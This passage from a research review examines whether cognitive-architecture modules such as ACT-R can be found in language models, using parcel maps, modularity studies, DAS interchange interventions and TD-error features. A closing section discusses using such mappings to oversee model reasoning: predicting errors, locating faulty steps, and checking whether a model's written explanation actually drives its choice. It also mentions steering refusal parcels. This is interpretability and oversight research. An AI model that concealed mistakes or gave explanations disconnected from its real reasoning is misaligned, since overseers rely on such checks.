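where *z* puts both terms on the same scale. *R* combines the parcel's activity on the capability's datasets with the effect of manipulating the parcel on the probability of correct answers. *Q* is the similarity between the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability. Half the weight thus depends on wording, which favours a link between a parcel called "Fact-Retrieval Core" and the capability "information retrieval" whatever the parcel does.

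### Interventions and brain data

Sun and colleagues manipulate a parcel by adding its features' directions to the hidden states or subtracting them. Suppressing parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This is weaker confirmation of the links than it seems, because they had already been determined partly by the effects of such manipulations.

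The largest effect was on refusals. Sun and colleagues strengthened the parcels that were most over-active in successful refusals and weakened those most over-active in failures. This raised the share of harmful requests refused in the AdvBench benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6% in Gemma 2 2B and from 72.4% to 79.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose the parcels by activity, not by label, so the result would be the same if every label were wrong. A model that refused every request would score 100% on this test, and a comparison with randomly chosen parcels would show how specific the effect is.

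The parcels also predict brain activity. Eight people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner, and a regression on the parcels predicted how ten language-related regions responded to a story left out of the fitting.

| Input to the regression | Mean correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels | 0.407 |
| Gemma 2 2B hidden states (two versions) | 0.367 and 0.361 |
| BERT | 0.219 |
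| Word2Vec | 0.158 |
| Rate of words | 0.123 |

The improvement over ordinary hidden states could come from cognitive organisation or from having fewer inputs. Before adding time delays, the regression had 270 inputs per moment from the parcels and 2,304 from the hidden states, and a smaller set is easier to fit to limited data. Compressing the hidden states to 270 principal components would test whether the smaller number of inputs explains the improvement. In a second dataset, from ten people making decisions, the parcels' lead over the best baseline was only 0.011 (0.355 against 0.344).

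Sun and colleagues also used the map to extend a standard model of human decisions in that task. A language model proposed new mechanisms from summaries of parcel activity, while a second version used behaviour alone. On one set of held-out participants, a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better) was 262.45 with the parcel summaries, 268.73 without them and 268.77 for the original model. The extended model has explicit equations, so psychologists can test it like any other cognitive model. But the language model's output is partly random, so repeated runs would be needed to show that the parcel summaries reliably lead to better proposals.

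### Distributed skills or separate domains

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, mapped Llama 2 and two related models at a coarser scale. They divided the models into blocks of weights, which they call modules, though not in ACT-R's sense. They linked skills to the datasets that require them, and used pruning (removing weights) to estimate how much each block contributes to each dataset. They then combined these two sets of links to connect skills directly to blocks.

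A standard algorithm grouped the nodes into communities, which are sets of nodes linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. Each community of blocks had its own mix of skills, but the communities of skills did not match four categories from cognitive science: memory and other cognitive processes, executive function, language, and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are distributed, more like those in the brains of birds and small mammals than those in the human brain.

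If every dataset that requires planning also requires reading, the method gives the two skills the same links to blocks, even if the network handles them separately. A poor match with the four categories could therefore reflect the datasets as well as the network.

Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned only the blocks associated with a dataset's skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random blocks, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning all blocks worked best. The result is evidence about where a network can learn, which may differ from where it already performs a skill.

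*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found much sharper divisions in larger models. The study examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. A separate brain network supports each of these domains in people. For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference.

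The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing those neurons' activity with that from the alternative problem lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap recovered the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

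Shared vocabulary could produce some of this structure, since social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. Han and colleagues controlled for this by testing GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 may also represent the vocabulary less well than the large models, but further controls for similarity between prompts supported the same conclusion.

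The two studies differ in model size, units examined, tasks and categories, so their disagreement has no single obvious cause. Still, Han and colleagues' interventions support specialisation more strongly than the lack of a match in Bhandari and colleagues' network counts against it.

### Abilities inferred from text

*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities with hidden variables. One network converts a sentence from a worked solution into a long vector with only a few active coordinates, and another tries to reproduce the sentence from that vector. Liu and colleagues trained the two networks on about 860,000 mathematical solutions, then applied both to solutions by six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

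One study compared eight ways of rewriting a problem, such as paraphrasing it, removing a necessary condition or asking for the reverse calculation, and treated each as requiring a separate ability. Any two abilities shared 82–97% of their active coordinates. The remaining coordinates identified the ability with a precision of 0.72. Coordinates were 1.1 to 2.0 times as active in wrong solutions as in right ones, and using such signals to choose among candidate solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.5%.

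These vectors show how another network encodes the text of the solutions. Liu and colleagues defend this substitution by reporting that the second network's word probabilities are close to those of Qwen3-8B, with a divergence of about 1.6. If that figure is in nats per token, the second network gives Qwen3's tokens probabilities about five times lower, on average, than Qwen3 does, which is too large a difference to call close. The ability-specific coordinates may also reflect wording, since a solution to a problem with a missing condition is likely to say that something is missing. UniCog can therefore help to sort and check solutions, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-4o produced them.

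### Training the specialists in

Instead of searching for specialised parts, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built them. They copied every layer of a one-billion-parameter language model four times, and named the copies, or experts, Language, Logic, Social and World after four brain networks. At each layer, a small router sends each token to one expert. (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, put similar labels on prompts instead of parts of a network.)

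Training had three stages. First, the experts learned from 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert. Next, the router learned to choose between the experts. Finally, the whole network trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without such labels.

The experts largely remained specialised after the last stage. Removing the Logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, whereas removing the Social expert slightly increased it. Removing the Language expert usually reduced performance to chance on everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. These tests identified the Language and Logic experts but not the Social expert, possibly because the social test had only ten pairs of examples.

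The labels improved performance, but the gain over an ordinary network without experts was small. With Llama as the base, the specialised network averaged 36.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 33.6% for a version with sentences randomly assigned to experts and 35.8% for the ordinary network. With OLMo 2 as the base, the figures were 38.7%, 37.6% and 37.7%. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* extends the method to three-billion-parameter models and reports closer agreement with human behaviour on a set of psychological tasks.

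Experts in a network do not necessarily specialise this clearly when nobody assigns them subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a pre-registered study of Command A+ in which most of the apparent modularity of the model's 128 experts disappeared under causal testing.

### What a module asserts that a label does not

A functional label specifies the material or tasks for which part of a model is active. ACT-R's declarative module also has a defined input, output, capacity and retrieval time. Researchers can show that the module is wrong by finding that retrieval does not slow down as its equations predict, but they cannot test a label such as "fact retrieval" this way because it does not predict retrieval times.

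Even the label "retrieval" goes beyond the data, because Sun and colleagues built their map from features recorded while the model processed correct answers that were already in its input. A parcel that is active when an answer contains "France" might help to find that answer, or might only respond to the name of a country. Sun and colleagues caution that a shared task label does not imply the same computation in people and models. For example, a person has to store a list to recall it later, while a language model may be able to read it directly from the prompt.

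The experts in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* are closer to modules, because their boundaries are known and a researcher can switch them off. But each is a copy of a complete layer, with its own attention and learned knowledge. The Logic expert can therefore hold both facts and skills, which ACT-R assigns to separate modules. It also has no defined capacity or retrieval time.

The table lists the nearest candidates for each part of the Common Model and the measurements that would test them.

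| Common Model part | Nearest candidate | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Language neurons in early layers | Whether later parts depend on them for all input |
| Action | Parcels that affect refusal | Whether they control responses to harmless requests too |
| Working memory | The Logic expert, whose brain counterpart supports working memory | How many items it holds, and whether new items displace old ones |
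| Declarative memory | Parcels for facts about countries, celebrities and diseases | Whether one mechanism retrieves facts on all topics, and whether more facts per cue weaken it |
| Procedural memory | No clear candidate | Whether it selects one of several matching rules at a time |

Matching parcels to ACT-R modules by name alone can be misleading. NeuroCogMap's "Procedural Guidance" parcel, for example, seems to concern step-by-step instructions in the text, not the selection of rules.

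The Common Model also specifies connections, with most information passing through working memory. Sun and colleagues estimate connections between parcels by comparing the direction each earlier feature writes into the hidden state with the direction each later feature reads. In principle, researchers could check this network for a working-memory hub, much as Sibert and colleagues compared wirings of the brain. However, the estimate averages over all pairs of features in two parcels, so strong positive and negative connections cancel out. It also measures which influences are possible, which may differ from how information actually flows on a given task.

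### How much the choices decide

NeuroCogMap has 270 parcels partly because of how its builders scored the alternatives. They tried 10 to 300 parcels in steps of ten. Clustering quality made up 40% of the score, and the other 60% measured whether the parcels' descriptions were good and distinct, as judged largely by a language model. The same procedure gave 240 parcels for Llama 3.1 8B. Both numbers are convenient levels of detail rather than counts of a network's natural parts.

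Sun and colleagues also repeated the clustering with 16 settings. The average overlap between matching parcels was 0.79, well above chance in a permutation test. But the settings differed only in the number of iterations and how much the data were compressed beforehand. Changing the number of iterations made almost no difference, which shows that the procedure had converged. Between different levels of compression, the average overlap was about 0.73, and the lowest was 0.64. For parcels of equal size, 0.64 means that about a fifth of the features changed. A fuller check would also vary the number of parcels, the selectivity filter and the model that writes the labels.

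The choice of tasks matters even more for a comparison with ACT-R. Han and colleagues group tasks by domain and treat overlap between domains as evidence against modularity. A memory mechanism used in all four domains would therefore count as evidence against modularity. In UniCog, the same mechanism would belong to the large shared core rather than to the coordinates that distinguish abilities.

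Researchers could look for such a mechanism by varying the operation and the topic independently. They could test a network on recalling a learned fact, keeping track of a new item and choosing between rules, using problems about numbers, people and physical objects for each. If recalling facts about numbers shared more neurons with recalling facts about people than with keeping track of numbers, the network would be organised at least partly by operation, as the Common Model is. If it shared more with keeping track of numbers, topic would describe the organisation better, even if the clusters were relabelled as memory modules.

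## Causal tests and what they show about model reasoning

A network could use the same neurons to recall facts about numbers, people and physical objects, and still not recall them the way ACT-R does. To find out how it computes, researchers have to change a value inside the network and check whether its behaviour changes as a theory predicts. No one appears to have published a test of this kind for a complete ACT-R model in a language model. In the closest finished experiment, researchers found a signal in Llama 3 70B that resembles the error term of a standard learning rule. Switching the signal off made Llama worse at learning from rewards, but the signal seems to fit that rule better than ACT-R's.

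### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple procedure, such as a cognitive model, correctly describes a more complicated system, such as a neural network. To test such a high-level description, researchers assign each of the procedure's variables to a part of the network's hidden states, then make matching changes to both. If the description is correct, the changes should have the same effect on the network's output as on the procedure's.

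The usual change is an interchange intervention, which takes the part of the hidden state assigned to a variable from a run on one input (the source) and puts it into a run on another (the base). Making the same replacement in the high-level account gives the predicted output. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and account give the same output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

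A probe can read information that the network never uses. Swapping a variable is a better test because swapping an unused copy has no effect on the output.

The result depends on how researchers divide up the hidden state, as a small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes clear. A network has to decide whether two inputs are both true (1) or not. It has two hidden units,

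$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The high-level account has one variable for each input. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the first variable should turn the answer to "true". But if the researcher assigns that variable to $h_1$, the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94, or 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

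The account is right, but the assignment to hidden units is wrong because the units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The new hidden state after a swap is

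$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big[(I-M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where *R* is the rotation, *I* is the identity matrix, and *M* keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts *R* until the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level account as often as possible. The network itself does not change.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Cognitive scientists usually assume that people judge each pair separately and then compare the judgements. In the first layer of a small network trained on the task, DAS found an assignment for this account with an IIA of 1.00, whereas the best search over groups of ordinary neurons reached 0.60. A rival account, in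 which the network stores the identity of the first item, scored about 0.5, which is chance. The researchers also failed to find the first item's identity within the part holding "the first pair matches", so the network seems to represent sameness directly.

The result was different on a second task, in which BERT classified whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An account with a variable for whether the first word entails the second again reached an IIA of 1.00. But the coordinates assigned to that variable could be split into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of about 0.97. At that point, BERT represented the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. Someone looking for an ACT-R variable could likewise mistake the inputs to a calculation for its result, even when the part of the network being tested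 passes every swap.

DAS originally required researchers to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number and applies it to the language model Alpaca. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods for locating causal variables in language models. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Researchers still use the basic procedure in 2026, and recent papers mostly try to make its results more trustworthy. For instance, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops "anytime-valid" statistical evaluation, which lets researchers check results as they come in without inflating the error rate.

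### A hypothetical test with the factory model

The expert rule in Wu and colleagues' manufacturing model is simple enough to serve as a high-level account. In the published trace, the rule compares the increases in defects for pre-assembly (0.232) and assembly (0.289) and selects pre-assembly.

A language model would first have to make the same choices as the expert rule on nearly all prompts. The fine-tuned Llama 2 does not meet this condition, because it agreed with the ACT-R model only 66% of the time and was trained on a mix of novice, intermediate and expert decisions. Researchers would need to train a network on expert decisions alone. They could then use DAS to look for the part of the hidden state that encodes the increase for assembly.

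If they replace that part with its value from a prompt about another factory, where the increase for assembly is 0.15, the network should compare 0.232 with 0.15 and switch to assembly. But the switch is weak evidence if assembly is also the correct choice for the other factory, because the swapped part might hold the final decision instead of the number. A better source is a factory with increases of 0.10 for pre-assembly and 0.15 for assembly. Both prompts then lead to pre-assembly on their own, so only a mixture of the two leads to assembly.

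| Replacement in the base prompt | Pre-assembly | Assembly | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.289 | Pre-assembly |
| Assembly only | 0.232 | 0.15 | Assembly |
| Pre-assembly only | 0.10 | 0.289 | Pre-assembly |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.15 | Pre-assembly |

Researchers can also use the trace to test the order of the steps. The ACT-R model first calculates a weight for each section, 0.484 for pre-assembly and 0.516 for assembly, then multiplies these weights by 0.48 and 0.56 to estimate the increases. Replacing the assembly weight with 0.40 should therefore lower the increase for assembly to 0.224 and switch the choice from pre-assembly to assembly, while a weight of 0.45 gives 0.252 and should not change the choice. If the researchers lower the weight to 0.40 but restore the increase for assembly to 0.289, the choice should return to pre-assembly.

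Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) needs a baseline. If only 30 of 100 swaps should change the network's choice, swapping coordinates that the network ignores would still score 70%. Researchers should report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the choice and swaps that should not.

Several results would count against the mapping:

- The network keeps choosing pre-assembly after the swap to 0.15, even though a probe can read the increase from the swapped coordinates. The network would then carry the number there without using it.
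- The choice switches whenever the increase for assembly falls below some fixed value, such as 0.2. Under the expert rule, the switching point has to move with the increase for pre-assembly.
- Swapping in the same value, 0.289, from a different factory changes the choice, so the coordinates must carry something else.
- The part assigned to the increase splits into cycle time and equipment effectiveness, as the entailment variable in BERT split into two words.
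- A simpler rule, such as choosing the section with the higher equipment effectiveness, predicts the swaps equally well.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the final output of the high-level account, not its variables or mechanisms. Two procedures that give the same outputs for all the tested swaps therefore get the same score. To distinguish them, researchers have to include swaps for which the procedures give different outputs.

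A failed swap is also hard to interpret. The increase might be in another layer, or mixing two prompts might produce a hidden state unlike any the network normally reaches, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Swapping an equally large but unrelated part would show how much the swap itself disrupts the network. A single failure would refute only one mapping, but if swaps failed in every layer of a network that makes the right choices, that would be good evidence that the network does not use the expert rule.

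### A learning signal in Llama

The closest experiment to a test of an ACT-R variable is about learning from rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the quantities of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate *Q* of the future reward for each action *a* in each state *s*. After each action it calculates a temporal difference (TD) error and moves the estimate by a fraction of it:

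$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a similar signal in the brain.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. Llama 3 70B often learned the best strategy from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance.

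Q-learning predicted Llama's choices modestly better than a version that considers only immediate rewards, with negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, respectively. If these totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of 55%, compared with 54% for the other version.

Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of all 80 layers and compared the resulting features with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The highest correlation in this large search was 0.58, for a feature in layer 34 that accounted for about a third of the variance in the errors. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and behaved less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its behaviour less like Q-learning. Setting the TD feature to a strongly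 negative value weakened the correlations of later layers with both *Q* and the TD error.

Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama read the moves and rewards of simulated Q-learners navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying sequences. Switching off four features that each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or more reduced its accuracy significantly, while switching off control features made little difference.

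The other task had no rewards. Llama was given a random walk through a network of 15 places in three clusters and had to predict the next place. TD learning can also build a map of which places tend to follow which, and the errors from learning this map correlated with Llama's features at up to 0.60. A measure of surprise based on counting transitions reached 0.18. Even perfect knowledge of the network would give only about 25% accuracy, because there were about four possible next places at each step. Switching off the best TD feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

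The interventions show that the features matter to Llama's behaviour, but not that they do what $\delta$ does in the equation, because switching a feature off tests only whether removing it impairs that behaviour. An interchange intervention would be more specific. For instance, researchers could take the feature's value from a round with a surprisingly large reward, put it into a round with an expected reward, and check whether Llama then chooses the rewarded action more often by the predicted amount. The controls could be stronger too, since a feature with a low correlation may rarely be active, and zeroing it would then change little. Control features matched for typical activity would make the comparison fairer.

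*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that transformers trained on maze tasks form internal representations with largely the same structure with and without rewards. This suggests another possible explanation, that a network learns a map of its surroundings and uses rewards only later, when it plans.

### The TD error and ACT-R's utility

ACT-R and Q-learning both change an estimate by a learning rate times the gap between a target and the current estimate. For the utility of an ACT-R production, this change is $\alpha(R - U)$. Wu and colleagues describe ACT-R's rule as an application of the TD algorithm, but Q-learning's target includes the estimated value of the next state, whereas ACT-R credits earlier productions directly once the reward arrives, with a deduction for elapsed time.

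Suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a player makes two choices, two seconds and one second before a reward of 10. In the first round, the Q-learner's first choice leads to a state with an estimated value of 0, so its error is 0 and its estimate does not change. The second choice has an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 2. ACT-R updates both productions in the first round. Their effective rewards are 8 and 9, so their utilities rise to 1.6 and 1.8.

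In the second round, the Q-learner has an error of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, when it reaches the intermediate state, before it has received any reward. ACT-R has no error at that point if the modeller delivers a reward only at the end. The feature in Llama jumps at unexpected transitions as well as unexpected rewards, so it fits the TD error better than it fits ACT-R's rule. This evidence is only suggestive, because Demircan and colleagues did not fit ACT-R to Llama's choices. Running an ACT-R model on the same rounds would give a second set of errors to compare with the feature.

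### The flexible-map objection

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers allow any reversible map between hidden states and variables, they can align almost any network with any algorithm that solves the same task. The main conditions are that every input produces a distinct hidden state in each layer and that the hidden states of each layer can produce every possible output. Then a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, matching each hidden state to the variable values the algorithm needs.

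This is a serious problem for comparisons with ACT-R. A network that makes expert factory decisions might compare the two defect increases, or it might recall a similar factory from its training data and copy that factory's answer. The theorem implies that an unrestricted map could give both accounts a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level account has one variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A high score with such a flexible map may therefore be due more to the map than to the network.

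One reply is to restrict the kind of map allowed, for example to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements a procedure always depends on which maps are permitted. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables that way.

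A linear search, however, would miss any variable that is stored non-linearly, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods did substantially better at locating causal variables. Linear maps can also inflate IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS could raise the IIA of an untrained network if its hidden layer was much larger than its input, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found a linear IIA above the model's own accuracy. Researchers should therefore report IIA for maps of several levels of complexity, and always include an untrained network. If the expert factory rule fits a trained network with a rotation but fits an untrained one only with an eight-layer map, the eight-layer map is probably computing most of the rule itself.

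Testing the map on new inputs is a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. For the factory model, researchers could fit the map on one range of cycle times and test it on another, then reword the prompts. Finally, they could test it on a different problem with the same structure, such as choosing which hospital ward to speed up with the fewest added mistakes.

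Researchers should also compare rival architectures under the same restrictions, with the same number of coordinates and the same amount of training. A high IIA is little evidence for ACT-R if an account without buffers or productions scores as well. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that several algorithms can align with one network, so more than one architecture may score well. In the pairs task, an account in which the network evaluates only the first pair separately scored up to 0.99, close to the full account. This is expected, because a network that evaluates both pairs separately also evaluates the first one separately. Comparing rival accounts is informative only when they predict different outputs for some of the swaps.

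### What a full ACT-R test would need

The factory example tests one rule in one decision. A complete ACT-R model runs in cycles, so researchers would have to unroll it, with a separate variable for each buffer at each step. The expert decision in the published trace involves 11 productions. Tracking only the goal and imaginal buffers after each one would require 22 variables, not counting utilities or ACT-R activations. Researchers would then have to use DAS to locate each variable in the network, in an order that the network's layers and tokens allow.

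ACT-R's noise also makes standard IIA hard to apply, because IIA checks for one correct answer. In the earlier example of two productions with utilities of 2 and 1, the first should fire 88% of the time. Replacing its utility with 1 should reduce this to 50%. If the network's probability fell only to 60%, the change would be in the right direction but too small, and a test that checks only the most likely answer would not detect the difference. Researchers would need to compare the network's probabilities with ACT-R's.

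Searching for a single variable would be a more realistic start. The contents of the imaginal buffer during the expert decision are good candidates because they are plain numbers, the trace shows when each one appears, and each has a clear effect on the choice.

### Uses for overseeing a model's reasoning

If such a mapping held up, an overseer could predict some errors before they happen. Suppose the part of the network that holds the increase for assembly contains 0.15 when the correct value is 0.289. The overseer could tell that the network is about to choose the wrong section, and why. Such errors fit Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of representation, under which a part of a network represents something only if it carries information about it, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it.

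*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) supports the general idea. It takes high-level accounts that earlier research had verified, locates their variables in language models, and uses them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. A mapping is most useful to an overseer on such inputs, where there are no known answers to check against.

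Causal tests could also help locate a faulty step. After a wrong factory decision, the overseer could replace each intermediate value in turn with the correct one. If correcting the weight for assembly fixes the choice, but correcting the weight for pre-assembly does not, the fault is probably in the calculation of the assembly weight or something it depends on.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, come closer to a working tool, though they don't use ACT-R. They identified "value neurons", which predict whether a model will reach the right answer, and "dopamine neurons", which track how much each paragraph of its reasoning changes the chance of success. They estimated that chance by letting the model finish its answer many times from each point. In one example, a dopamine neuron's activation dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

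Using these neurons to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step raised accuracy on mathematics problems to 72.3%, averaged over three models. Choosing at random gave 66.1%, and asking the model to judge the candidates gave 67.3%. Xu and colleagues used the best-performing layer, which would inflate the result if they selected that layer using the same problems. They also trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so it may not detect smaller mistakes.

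The value neurons predict errors in advance only slightly better than question length does. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, they ranked the pair correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length. They do seem to matter for reasoning. Zeroing the 1% of coordinates selected as value neurons in one layer lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across four layers, while zeroing random coordinates hardly changed it. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values.

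A drop in a dopamine neuron's firing indicates that something has gone wrong, but not what. An ACT-R mapping could show what went wrong, such as the network retrieving the wrong fact or losing track of its goal.

The third use is checking a model's stated reasoning. A model might write that assembly would add more defects and then choose pre-assembly. To check whether this comparison produced the choice, an overseer could keep the written explanation fixed and replace the internal value for assembly with a different one. If the choice changes, it depends on something other than the written explanation. If it doesn't change, the model may be relying on the explanation, which later tokens can attend to, or on a different reason. Editing the figure in the text would help distinguish these two cases. Nobody appears to have run this test with ACT-R variables.

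All of these uses are limited to situations where the mapping works. An IIA of 95% on factory decisions means that the mapping fails to predict the result of one swap in twenty, and it doesn't show how the same model would reason when asked to write code or conceal a mistake.

### Whether human modules are the right hypotheses

Researchers usually base a high-level account on what they already know about a task, which comes largely from people. This has worked in some cases. The account that fitted the pairs task came from cognitive science, and Llama developed signals resembling TD errors although it was originally trained to predict text. An architecture such as ACT-R also commits researchers to particular steps and equations before they examine the network, which leaves less room to adjust the account to the data.

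People and language models also make some of the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on everyday questions about cause and effect, such as what happens when someone spills a glass of water. Small changes in wording or format led to seemingly unpredictable errors in both. A theory that explains the human errors is a sensible starting point for explaining the models' errors, although similar errors can have different causes.

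But theories of human cognition can also fit part of a model's behaviour and miss the rest. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models a total of 140,000 choices between products. Under the theory they tested, context changes what kind of problem people think they face and shifts their attention between features such as price and quality. Context changed the models' choices and how they categorised the problem, much as it does in people, but it did not reliably shift the weight they gave to price and quality. The researchers conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from human ones, although the choices alone could have suggested the opposite.

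DAS adds to this risk because it can find only the variables that someone proposes. Suppose a network recalls facts through dozens of attention heads at once, without selecting a single item. A search for ACT-R's retrieval buffer would still return the best available match, perhaps with an IIA of 0.8, and a researcher could mistake that part of the network for a buffer.

This risk is a reason to study the failed swaps while continuing to test human hypotheses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing and improving a causal abstraction. Such a diagnosis could start with the 20% of swaps that the buffer account predicts incorrectly. If these failures occur mainly when two facts are equally relevant, the network may be combining the facts where ACT-R would choose one. Researchers could then add a variable for the combination and test it in the same way, even if it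 corresponds to nothing in human memory.
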